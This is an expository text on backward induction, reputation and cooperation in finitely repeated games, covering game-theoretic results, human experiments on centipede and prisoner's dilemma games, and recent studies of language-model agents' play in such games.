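Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and defect there, which raises the total payoff by 1, or 0.001 per round in a 1,000-round game. If players are satisfied with an average payoff within ε of the best possible, steady cooperation is acceptable once the game has more than 1/ε rounds. For any fixed number of rounds, a small enough ε rules out steady cooperation.

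Cooperation here depends on when the players assess the gain. Averaged over the whole game, a gain of 1 point is trivial, but a player in the last round is choosing between 3 and 4. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) requires each action to be nearly optimal when the player takes it. If ε is less than 1 by this standard, both players must defect in the last round, and cooperation unravels as usual if they do not randomise. Radner's kind of tolerance is therefore a better description of people who choose a plan at the start and stick to it than of people who reconsider in every round.

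### Players who cannot count to the end

A player who plans to defect only in round 1,000 has to keep track of the rounds. Neyman's 1985 *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* considers players whose strategies have limited complexity. One can picture such a strategy as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's last action then determines the next state.

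A machine needs only two states to cooperate until its opponent defects and then defect forever. Suppose a machine with 999 states faces this strategy in a game of 1,000 rounds. If it cooperates in the first 999 rounds, it has either used all its states or started repeating them, so it must cooperate in the last round too. It can defect in round 999, but it would then get 4 + 1 in the last two rounds instead of 3 + 3. Two machines with between 2 and 999 states each can therefore cooperate throughout in equilibrium. With a thousandth state, either could defect in the last round alone, and this equilibrium would disappear.

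The limit on memory need not be severe, since a machine with 999 states can follow very complicated strategies. Both players may also choose perfectly rationally among the strategies available to them and have common knowledge of the game's length. They cooperate because the one profitable deviation is slightly too complex for their machines to carry out.

### Surprise moves in the centipede game

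Alan and Fiona's game of stopping and passing was a centipede game, a type Rosenthal introduced in 1981. A three-move version is enough to show why theorists disagree about backward induction.

| What happens | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Row stops at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row passes, Column stops at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both pass, Row stops at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Row passes again at move 3 | 2 | 4 |

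By backward induction, Row would stop at move 3, so Column would stop at move 2, and Row therefore stops at move 1. Robert Aumann derived this in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995). In his model, each player has a plan for every move, including moves that nobody will reach. A player is rational at a move if she does not know of another plan that would give her more from that move on. Aumann assumes common knowledge that the players are rational at *every* move, and proves they then follow backward induction in any game of this kind without ties.

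In this model, Column's knowledge is what she knows before the game begins. A pass by Row would contradict that knowledge, but Aumann still uses it to evaluate her plan for move 2, so she remains certain that Row would stop at move 3.

Philip Reny's *Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information* (1993) shows that in many games rationality cannot remain common belief at every move. Suppose that at move 2, after seeing Row pass, Column believes three things: Row is rational, he believes that she is rational, and he believes that she believes that he is. If all three were true, Row would have expected her to stop, so he would have stopped first. Because he passed, she must give up at least one of these beliefs.

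Her choice depends on which belief she gives up. If she decides that Row misjudged *her*, she still expects him to stop at move 3, so she stops. If she decides that he is not rational, she may expect him to pass again, and she should pass too if she thinks this is at least 1/3 likely. A rational Row who thinks it at least 1/3 likely that she will pass should therefore pass at move 1.

Elchanan Ben-Porath's *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games* (1997) assumes common certainty of rationality only at the start. Certainty here means belief with probability 1, which a player can abandon if something she thought impossible happens. For example, Column may begin certain that Row will stop at once, but conclude after he passes that he always passes. Row may suspect that she would react this way, so he passes. She is surprised and passes too, and he stops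 at move 3 with a payoff of 3. Both acted rationally throughout, and at the start both were certain of each other's rationality, certain that the other was certain of it, and so on.

| | Aumann | Reny | Ben-Porath |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the players must hold the belief in rationality | before play, about every move | at each move, once play reaches it | before play only |
| Column's view of Row after he passes | she still expects him to stop at move 3 | she must give up part of the common belief | she may believe anything about him |
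| What follows in the three-move game | Row stops at move 1 | Column cannot meet the requirement at move 2 | anything except a pass at move 3 |

The three results are therefore compatible. Aumann's premise gives the backward-induction prediction because it specifies in advance how Column would interpret a pass, while the weaker premises leave this open. A forecaster who uses the prediction needs a reason to think a surprised player would regard the surprise as uninformative.

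Column might regard it that way if she thought Row had moved by mistake. Halpern and Moses characterise sequential equilibrium with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Every move then has positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies even after an unexpected move. If Row's mistakes at different moves are independent, Column still expects him to stop at move 3, and backward induction holds.

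If Column also suspects that Row may be committed to passing, her response to a pass depends on the ratio of that probability to the probability of a slip, even when both are tiny. Suppose that a rational Row plans to stop but has a one-in-a-million chance of passing by mistake, and that Row has a one-in-a-billion chance of being committed to passing. After a pass, Column puts the probability that he is committed at about 0.1 per cent, so she stops. If the two probabilities are swapped, she puts it at about 99.9 per cent and passes, so a rational Row no longer wants to stop at once.

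Without slips, a one-in-a-thousand chance that Row is committed to passing has little effect in such a short game. In equilibrium, Row passes at move 1 with a total probability of only 0.3 per cent. But Wolitzky notes that in a long centipede game where each player has a small chance of being committed to passing, the players pass until the last few rounds.

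## What people do in these games

Backward induction predicts that the first player in a centipede game stops at once. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey ran the first experiment with such games in 1992. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the behaviour in that experiment as "grossly inconsistent" with the prediction. Other researchers have since found similar departures in games of different lengths, with different payoffs and with three players. Levitt, List and Sadoff found them in 2011 among chess players, who are practised at looking ahead.

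One of the games that Hu and colleagues used has six moves and the following payoffs.

| Who stops | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| Row at move 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Column at move 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Row at move 3 | 16 | 4 |
| Column at move 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Row at move 5 | 64 | 16 |
| Column at move 6 | 32 | 128 |
| Nobody | 256 | 64 |

Together, the players get 5 if Row stops at once and 320 if neither ever stops, so anyone who cares about the other player has a good reason to pass. In 1996, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tried games in which the total never changes. An immediate stop divides it equally, and later stops divide it less and less equally. People departed from the prediction here too, so wanting to enlarge the total cannot be their only reason for passing.

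### Asking for a plan instead of a move

An experimenter can let the players move in turn, which Hu and colleagues call the direct response method, or ask each player for a plan in advance. In the reduced strategy method, Row chooses whether to stop at his first, second or third opportunity, or never. In the full strategy method, he chooses between stopping and passing at every opportunity, including any he wouldn't reach because he had planned to stop earlier.

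Standard game theory predicts an immediate stop in all three cases. Hu and colleagues expected a difference because of a level-k model that Lin and Palfrey published in 2024. Its level-0 players choose at random among their available options. When they move in turn, they stop at their first opportunity half the time, and one time in eight they never stop. When they instead pick one of four plans, they choose each with probability one quarter, so they tend to stop later.

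This affects players who think harder. Suppose Row believes Column is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. A level-1 Column passes twice and stops at move 6. At move 5, Row can stop and get 64. If he passes, he gets 32 against a level-1 Column and an average of 144 against a level-0 Column, who is equally likely to pass or stop.

If the players move in turn, a level-0 Column reaches move 5 only a quarter of the time. Row therefore puts the probability that Column is level 0 at 1/5, expects 54.4 from passing, and stops. If the players choose plans in advance, a level-0 Column reaches move 5 half the time. Row then puts that probability at 1/3 and expects 69.3 from passing, so he plans never to stop.

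Hu and colleagues had each participant play six games under all three methods. They chose the payoffs after a pilot with 16 people in Taiwan, so that the model predicted a large difference in three games and a small one in the other three. In all six, people stopped later when they chose among the four plans. The model predicts no difference between the full strategy method and moving in turn, and they found none in five of the six games. The sizes of the differences matched the model's predictions only after Hu and colleagues also allowed for mistakes that become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff.

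Earlier evidence on such effects is mixed. García-Pola and colleagues found in 2020 that in three of four centipede games, people stopped earlier when they moved in turn. The exception was a game where the level-k model predicts no effect. But Brandts and Charness surveyed 29 comparisons across many kinds of game in 2011 and found no difference in 16, a difference in four and mixed results in nine.

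The new results favour limited reasoning over altruism as an explanation of this difference, because a player who cares about the other's payoff has the same reason to pass under all three methods. The results also mean that the rate of early stopping depends partly on how the experimenter asked the question, so comparing rates from studies that used different methods requires care.

### A lender and a borrower

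*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested Kreps and Wilson's reputation theory with a lending game. A lender decides whether to make a loan, and if she does, the borrower repays or reneges. They play this eight times. Most borrowers earn more by reneging, but each has a small, known probability of being given payoffs that favor repayment. According to the theory, even borrowers who earn more by reneging should repay early on, to look like those who prefer to repay, and renege more and more often towards the end.

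Camerer and Weigelt report that behaviour was roughly a sequential equilibrium in which people acted as though there was an additional chance of about 17 per cent that a borrower would repay when he had no financial reason to. Camerer and Weigelt call this a "homemade prior" because participants brought it to the experiment.

Adding the homemade prior can make a large difference to the prediction. Suppose a lender breaks even when repayment is 75 per cent likely, and later loans are valuable enough that a borrower wants a reputation for honesty. As in the chain-store game, the lender is certain to lend with n loans left if she thinks the probability that the borrower is honest is above 0.75ⁿ. If the experimenters make 5 per cent of borrowers honest, she should refuse even the first of the eight loans, because 0.75⁸ is about 10 per cent. With the homemade prior added, she puts the probability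 at about 21 per cent and should make the first three loans.

Camerer and Weigelt estimated the 17 per cent from the behaviour it was meant to explain, so a stricter test is whether the same figure works in another experiment. Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, obtained similar results with the original payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically in a direction the theory did not predict. No homemade prior of the kind Camerer and Weigelt proposed could explain this change, and the priors Ochs and Neral estimated from their own data were inconsistent with the earlier estimate.

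The theory's predictions about how payoffs affect behaviour are unintuitive, because when both sides randomise, as in the chain-store game, each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs. People may understand that a good record is worth having without adjusting their behaviour to the other side's payoffs. The lending experiments therefore support the general idea of reputation building better than they support the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson calculated.

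### Partners and strangers

Kreps and colleagues showed that a small chance of facing a tit-for-tat player can sustain cooperation in a long prisoner's dilemma. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested this by varying whether participants could build a reputation and how likely they thought it was that their opponent was irrational or altruistic. They report that participants' responses strongly supported the reputation model.

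*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) later re-analysed ten-round games from this experiment, among other data. In the first game, 36 per cent of participants cooperated in the opening round and 14 per cent in the final round. By the last game, 86 per cent cooperated in the opening round and 0 per cent in the final round. The first defection came in round 1.5 on average at the start of the experiment and in round 5.5 at the end. People had apparently learnt to cooperate early and stop before the end, as someone imitating a tit-for-tat player would.

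Andreoni and Miller also had a group who could not build reputations. These participants kept cooperating at a steady rate even after 200 single-round games, even though cooperating could not benefit them in later rounds. Andreoni and Miller conclude that a significant number of people are altruistic, and that the reputations in the other group were therefore "well-deserved".

If so, it is harder to explain why nobody in the repeated games cooperated in the last round of the last game. An unconditional altruist would have cooperated, but a person who cooperates only with cooperative partners might not have, since the partner had usually defected by then. The two findings are compatible if most of the altruists were conditional cooperators.

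These experiments also provide little evidence about very small doubts. With a homemade prior of 17 per cent or a visible minority of altruists, the chance of meeting a cooperative type is far above the one in a thousand that is enough, in theory, to change the prediction for a long game. Experimenters also cannot make participants certain that strangers are rational. They can therefore observe behaviour at some moderate level of doubt, but cannot compare behaviour under no doubt with behaviour under almost none.

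### Length and risk

Backward induction predicts defection in every round, however long the game is. Embrey and colleagues compared this prediction with the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 participants in total. The ranges below cover games with different payoffs and, for the ten-round games, three different experiments.

| Rounds in each game | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, last game | Last-round cooperation, last game |
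|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18–32% | 13–14% | 5–11% |
| 4 | 37–44% | 32–34% | 8–12% |
| 8 | 43–50% | 63–87% | 3–23% |
| 10 | 36–61% | 67–93% | 0–27% |

A common explanation for this pattern is that people can't think backwards through many rounds. But a longer game also gives people more reason to cooperate early, because they have more to gain from a cooperative partner and no more to lose to one who always defects.

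Embrey and colleagues ran an experiment to separate these two effects. New York University undergraduates played 20 or 30 games, each against a randomly chosen partner, and earned between $12.29 and $34.70 for a session of about an hour and a half. In every version of the game, each player earned 51 points per round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 points and the cooperator got 5. In the "easy" version, the defector got 63 and the cooperator got 22.

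In the easy version with eight rounds, two people who cooperate until someone defects get 408 points each, while someone who always defects against such a partner gets 63 + 7 × 39 = 336. Starting with cooperation therefore gains 72 points against a cooperative partner and loses 17 against one who always defects. If these are the only two strategies, starting with cooperation gives a higher expected score when the chance that the partner is cooperative is more than 17/89, or about 19 per cent.

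| Version | Confidence needed to cooperate | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The main test compares the two middle rows, which require the same confidence even though one game is twice as long as the other. If people cooperate because they can't reason back from a distant last round, they should cooperate more in the longer game. Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference. In the earlier experiments, the number of rounds also had no significant effect on first-round cooperation once they took the required confidence into account.

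Length may also affect cooperation in other ways. In the later games, first-round cooperation was 12 points higher in the eight-round version, which is the direction that limited reasoning predicts. With only three sessions per version, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference. But the confidence needed to cooperate clearly matters more than the number of backward steps.

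This confidence is similar to the 2/3 that a player needed to choose B in the electronic mail game. Under risk dominance, behaviour should switch at 50 per cent, but in the experiment many people still defect at 41 per cent and some cooperate at 100 per cent. This is consistent with a gradual decline in cooperation, although three values are too few to rule out a steeper drop between them.

### Why cooperation unravels slowly

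Selten and Stoecker reported in 1986 that people learn to defect earlier, but in Andreoni and Miller's data the first defection moved later. Embrey and colleagues think both can happen because people are learning two things at once.

At first, many participants switch between cooperation and defection. With experience, they settle on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until their partner defects, and defect from then on. In the easy eight-round version, 57 per cent of play fitted such a strategy in the first game and 89 per cent in the last. The share rose in every experiment where it could be measured. Someone who plans to defect from round 5, but at first often defects earlier by mistake, will defect later on average as the mistakes disappear.

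Meanwhile, people move the threshold to earlier rounds. If your partner will first defect in round 7, your best reply is to defect in round 6. In the easy eight-round version, among games with no defection in the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Overall cooperation in this version rose from 48 per cent in the first game to 61 per cent in the eighth, then fell to 52 per cent in the thirtieth, so an experiment that stopped after eight games would have suggested that experience makes people more cooperative.

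The payoffs help explain the slow pace. A player who defects one round before the partner, instead of in the same round, gains 12 points in the easy version (3.6 cents in most sessions) and 36 in the difficult one. If the partner had planned to defect earlier, a player who waits loses 17 points in the easy version and 34 in the difficult one. People have little reason to hurry in the easy version, as Radner's model of players who settle for nearly the best payoff would suggest.

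Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated many more games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation remained after 1,000 games but was still declining. When they gave the simulated participants from this version the difficult payoffs, cooperation fell below 10 per cent within 50 games, so the difference in speed comes mainly from the payoffs rather than from who was in each group. However, the simulations extrapolate far beyond the 30 games played, and Embrey and colleagues do not rule out that cooperation would eventually level off.

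Backward induction fits this evidence better than players' first few games suggest. As players gain experience, their play moves toward what it predicts, even when it is a poor guide to what they do in a particular game. Forecasting a game between experienced players therefore requires knowing how many similar games they have played and how much they gain from each step of unravelling.

### Telling altruism, reputation and limited reasoning apart

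Early cooperation in a repeated game fits all three explanations. An altruist likes the result, a selfish player may want a reputation, and a player who doesn't look far ahead may not notice that the last round matters. Experiments can distinguish between them only by changing something that would affect cooperation under one explanation but not the others.

People in Andreoni and Miller's second group changed partners after every round, so they could not build a reputation. Their persistent cooperation is therefore good evidence for altruism, or at least for a habit of cooperating. The last round with a fixed partner offers a similar check. In the new experiment, 88 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round of the easy eight-round version, but only 3 or 4 per cent cooperated in the last round of the later games. This could mean that reputation had lost its value, or that people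 no longer expected their partners to be kind. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to tell these explanations apart, by Reuben and Suetens in 2012 and by Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter in 2014. Both found that cooperation was mainly strategic.

Computer opponents help researchers test for altruism because no person benefits from kindness to a computer. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West compared how people played against computers and against other people in a public-goods game, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They concluded in 2016 that much of what researchers had called altruism was confusion about how to earn the most money. The result is a reason not to count every cooperative choice as a sign of altruism, although a public-goods game differs from a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

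Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants in prisoner's dilemmas with and without a fixed last round what they expected their partners to do. Participants' beliefs were generally accurate, with some systematic errors, and they expected behaviour to develop differently in the two kinds of game. So overlooking the ending is unlikely to be why most people cooperate early in a finite game. They seem to expect others to cooperate early, and they are largely right.

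Kreps and colleagues' model treats committed types as a fixed part of the population, but Embrey and colleagues found that people's beliefs changed a great deal from game to game. Cooperation unravelled only somewhat faster when they removed the most cooperative participants from their simulations, and they found nobody who cooperated regardless of what the partner did. Reputation probably contributes to early cooperation, but players also cooperate because they are unsure which round their partners will defect in, and they can be unsure of this even if nobody is committed to a rule.

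### Knowledge that the players partly share

In 2014, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker tested a version of the coordinated attack problem with a story about a butcher and a baker. Each can work alone for a guaranteed profit of 1. If both make hot dogs when the price is high, they get 1.1 each, but someone who tries this alone gets nothing. When the price is low, they get only 0.4 each from working together. The participants read that the price was high and decided whether to try making hot dogs.

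The experimenters varied what the two players knew about each other. The table describes the conditions from the baker's side. Its last column lists the highest p for which the baker p-believes that the high price is common p-belief, calculated using the method and assumptions in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016).

| Condition | What the two know | Order of mutual knowledge | Common p-belief |
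|---|---|---|---|
| Private | the baker knows the price but has no sign that the butcher does | none | 25% |
| Secondary | both know the price, but the butcher isn't aware that the baker does | 1 | 50% |
| Tertiary | each also knows that the other knows, but the butcher isn't aware that the baker knows this about him | 2 | 50% |
| Public | a loudspeaker announced the price | every order | 100% |

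People rarely tried to coordinate in the private condition and often did after the public announcement. The rates in the secondary and tertiary conditions were similar and fell between those two. If people were responding to the order of mutual knowledge, they should have tried to coordinate more often in the tertiary condition than in the secondary one.

Common p-belief explains the similarity. Krafft and colleagues interpret "not aware" to mean that the butcher could have been told and puts even odds on the possibility that he wasn't. In the secondary condition he is unsure whether the baker knows the price, and in the tertiary condition he is unsure about something one level higher. Common p-belief is limited by the least certain belief in the chain, which is held with 50 per cent confidence in both conditions.

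Working together is worthwhile only for someone who is at least 91 per cent (1/1.1) confident that the other will take part, so a rational player following the equilibrium that Krafft and colleagues analyse would try only after the public announcement. The actual rates rose more gradually. Krafft and colleagues therefore propose that people match probabilities, trying half the time if common p-belief is 50 per cent. This model fitted the data better than the rational model and two level-k models, although a level-k model with the same kind of probability matching was a fairly close second.

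With only four conditions, Krafft and colleagues had no separate data to test the model on, and they chose some of its assumptions partly because doing so improved the fit. One assumption was that the price is high on 25 per cent of days. If it were high on half of days, the model would predict a 50 per cent rate in the private condition too, and would no longer explain why people were so reluctant there. The equality between the two middle conditions doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the more convincing part of the evidence.

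The rational model also has trouble explaining how people respond to payoffs. If working together paid 2 instead of 1.1, a rational player would need to be only 50 per cent confident that the other would join in. But in two-player experiments by Thomas and colleagues, people behaved much the same when the payoffs changed. We would expect this if people match probabilities, or if they follow a rule such as "join in after a public announcement" without calculating the risk.

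A group's average can also change gradually when each member switches sharply at a different point. One participant might treat the tertiary condition as practically common knowledge and try to coordinate, while another notices the missing level and stays out, so the group shows an intermediate rate. Krafft and colleagues mention differences in interpretation as a possible reason for their model's success. An experiment could test this by having the same people choose at many levels of confidence, with the probabilities stated and real money at stake. People with sharp cutoffs would each switch once, whereas people who match probabilities would keep changing their answers when given the same choice repeatedly.

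Krafft and colleagues also asked whether their model would help a computer agent work with people. They simulated an agent that assumes its human partner matches probabilities and then chooses its own best reply. It did well when risk was low and when it was high, while simpler rules, such as trying whenever the agent knows the price is high, did well in only one of these cases. But they used the same human data to fit the model and to score the agent, and they assumed that people would behave the same way when the risk changed.

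## What language-model agents do in these games

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Researchers turn it into a player by describing a game in a prompt and treating the reply as a move. They can run thousands of games this way and change a single sentence of the prompt between games. But they cannot fix the model's beliefs, just as they cannot fix a person's. Even if they write in the prompt that the opponent is rational, the model may not act on it.

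### The last round of ten

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. The models date from 2024 to early 2026. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds, the payoffs and everything that had happened so far. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points per round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0.

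Sixteen models, most of them small, played against one another, against copies of themselves and against scripted opponents such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripted opponents, with one trial for each pairing of game and script.

The models behaved similarly in competitive games such as auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often some of them cooperated in particular rounds and how they responded to the opponent's previous move.

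| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
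| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

These rates combine four versions of the prisoner's dilemma with public-goods games and other social dilemmas. In one of those other dilemmas, players harvest a shared stock that collapses if they take too much, so even a selfish player may have a reason to hold back in the last round. Backward induction therefore does not predict a combined cooperation rate of exactly zero.

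The sample sizes are also less clear than they should be. Affonso's notes mention as few as seven sequences for a frontier model, but the percentages fit the larger counts in the tables. Opus 4.6's 56.9 per cent is 41 out of 72 trials, and no fraction of seven gives that percentage. Gemini 3 Pro's zero is out of 61. The gap between the two models is too large to be chance, although the figure for Opus 4.6 could easily be ten percentage points off.

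Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may just not apply backward induction. The table fits a player that ignores the round number, since Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 trials in round 9 and 41 in round 10. Its cooperation probably fell from 100 per cent in round 1 because many of the scripts defect and it usually defects in return. A model that cooperates in the last round is also not necessarily mistaken about its own payoffs. Affonso planned versions of the games with stated goals but did not run them at scale, so a model may have had no particular reason to maximise its points.

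GPT-5 Nano cooperated in at most 2.7 per cent of trials in any round. Backward induction predicts this, but so does the much simpler argument that defecting gives a higher payoff in any single round whatever the opponent does. Removing the known ending could distinguish the two explanations. A player that had reasoned backwards from round 10 would then have less reason to defect in round 1, while a player that considers only the current round would still defect.

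### Reputation or a single step of reasoning

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its trials through round 9, but in none of them in round 10. Affonso sees this as the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, in which a rational player imitates a cooperative type until near the end. The model's written reasoning often mentions trust and reputation until round 9, then switches to words such as "defect".

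A player that takes just one step of reasoning would behave the same way. It would cooperate by default, notice in round 10 that the opponent can no longer retaliate, and then defect and stop mentioning reputation. GPT-4.1, an older model from another developer, showed nearly the same drop, so the pattern does not seem specific to Gemini.

A player that reasoned further might well defect sooner. In the standard game, a player who defects only in round 10 gets 32 points from a tit-for-tat opponent, the most anyone can get. Against someone who also defects in round 10, it gets 28, but it would get 30 by defecting from round 9. If it could face either kind of opponent, waiting until round 10 is better than defecting from round 9 only if more than half of them play tit-for-tat. Gemini 3 Pro's opponents were all scripts, which have no beliefs about anyone's type, but the prompt did not include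 this information.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the length of the game and what the player reads about its opponent. The next table compares a player that works out its best plan from the odds, as reputation-building requires, with one that cooperates until it sees that it is in the last round. The table uses the standard game's payoffs.

| What the prompt includes | Player who calculates | Player who takes one step |
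|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds; 90% chance of tit-for-tat, otherwise an opponent who cooperates until someone defects or round 10 arrives | defects in round 10 only | defects in round 10 only |
| The same, with a 10% chance of tit-for-tat | defects from round 9 | defects in round 10 only |
| Ten rounds; 20% chance of an opponent who cooperates until someone defects and then always defects, otherwise an opponent who defects from the start | cooperates in round 1 | cooperates in round 1 |
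| The same, with two rounds | defects in round 1 | cooperates in round 1 |
| Ten rounds; an opponent whose moves are already fixed | defects throughout | defects in round 10 only |

The two-round case works because a short game leaves little time to profit from trust. With the two possible opponents in that row, trying cooperation is worthwhile in a ten-round game if the chance of facing the cooperative one exceeds 1/19, but in a two-round game only if it exceeds 1/3. Tit-for-tat would suit this test less well because a player could defect first and then restore trust by cooperating once. In the last row, the player cannot affect the opponent's later moves and so has no reputation to protect. The experimenter should also vary the opponent's behaviour separately from the description, because a model may respond to the moves it sees rather than the stated odds.

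### When one attack ends the game

Knowledge of the ending had a much stronger effect in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026). Two players repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game stops as soon as either attacks. Attacking alone is the best outcome for a player, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. The players were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and unspecified versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but only some players knew this.

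| Version | Games out of 80 that ended in an attack | Attacks in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown ending | 52 | 51 |
| Two players, known to end after ten periods | 80 | 60 |
| Three players, unknown ending | 65 | 59 |
| Two players with public messages, unknown ending | 34 | 33 |

When the players knew when the game would end, every game ended in an attack. In their written reasoning, they often worked back from period 10. Chupilkin classed 27 per cent of that reasoning as backward induction, compared with 1 per cent when the players did not know when the game would end.

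But much of this conflict would have happened without a known ending. When the ending was unknown, GPT-5 still fought in 95 per cent of its games, Gemini in 90 per cent and GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent. Sonnet provides the clearest evidence that a known ending matters, because it never fought when the ending was unknown and always fought when it was known. Overall, the known ending added only nine attacks in the first period. In most of the other games, peace lasted for a while but broke down before the last period. In only one game did peace last until an attack in period 10, which is when a player that reasons a single step would attack.

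The rules help explain why Chupilkin's players attacked much earlier than Affonso's Gemini 3 Pro defected. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who trusts the wrong opponent loses a little in one round and can then retaliate. In Chupilkin's game, an attack ends the game and leaves the victim with the worst outcome. A player who merely suspects that the other will attack in period 9 therefore has good reason to attack first.

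Chupilkin's prompt also ranks the outcomes without giving numbers and does not specify whether payoffs add up over periods. If they do not add up, attacking is better whatever the opponent does, and a long peace has no extra value. GPT-5's readiness to attack at once may therefore reflect how it interpreted the payoffs more than how deeply it reasoned.

Public messages made attacks rarer even though players didn't have to keep their promises. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that either player should announce an attack one period in advance. Both players could see every message, so the experiment could not separate the effect of making promises from the effect of each player knowing that the other had read them. Comparing public messages with private ones would show whether publicity matters for language models, as it did for people in the butcher and baker experiment.

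### Small models and unannounced endings

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for backward induction in one family of smaller models, Qwen 2.5, from 2024. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the game, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds. Every token a player contributes to a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6 of a token. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing in the last round and, by backward induction, nothing in the earlier rounds.

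People in the experiment that Teo used for comparison reduced their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model responded to the kind of game, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed ending than when it had one. Yet when Teo explicitly marked the last round, that model kept contributing its usual amount, except for a drop at one sampling temperature that Teo treats as noise.

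Teo concludes that these models retrieve a response that suits the general type of game instead of working one out from the current round. Another of Teo's games suggests the same. Players pick a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Since the average cannot exceed 100, no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everyone sees this, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and common knowledge of rationality leads to 0. The largest Qwen model answered 44.44 almost every time, which matches two steps of this argument, but a model that is so consistent may have learnt the number without the reasoning behind it. Smaller models mostly gave other answers, which got closer to 0 with model size only up to 14 billion parameters.

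Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in models larger than these, which would reconcile the result with Affonso's. But the two studies are hard to compare because they also use different games and models from different developers. Opus 4.6, one of the most capable models in Affonso's study, also ignored the last round.

To interpret cooperation near the end of a game, one has to check what the players knew about the ending. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier paper on this point. They had compared seven models' behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the backward-induction prediction for a game with a known ending. But the prompt showed only the current round number, so the models were not told that every game lasted 15 rounds.

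In the valid responses, the models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time right through to round 15. This would be a large departure from backward induction if the players knew when the game would end, but it can be an equilibrium if they didn't. For example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players can each cooperate until the other defects, as long as both think another round is at least 50 per cent likely.

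The audit also found that a length limit had cut off some replies before the model gave an answer. The software silently substituted fixed moves, and the strategic profile that the first paper had reported for the model Kimi K2 turned out to be invalid. A table of cooperation rates would not reveal this kind of error, because default moves look the same as chosen ones.

### How much changes from one version to the next

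Any figure for language models depends heavily on which ones the researcher tested. In Affonso's data, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. It rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3.

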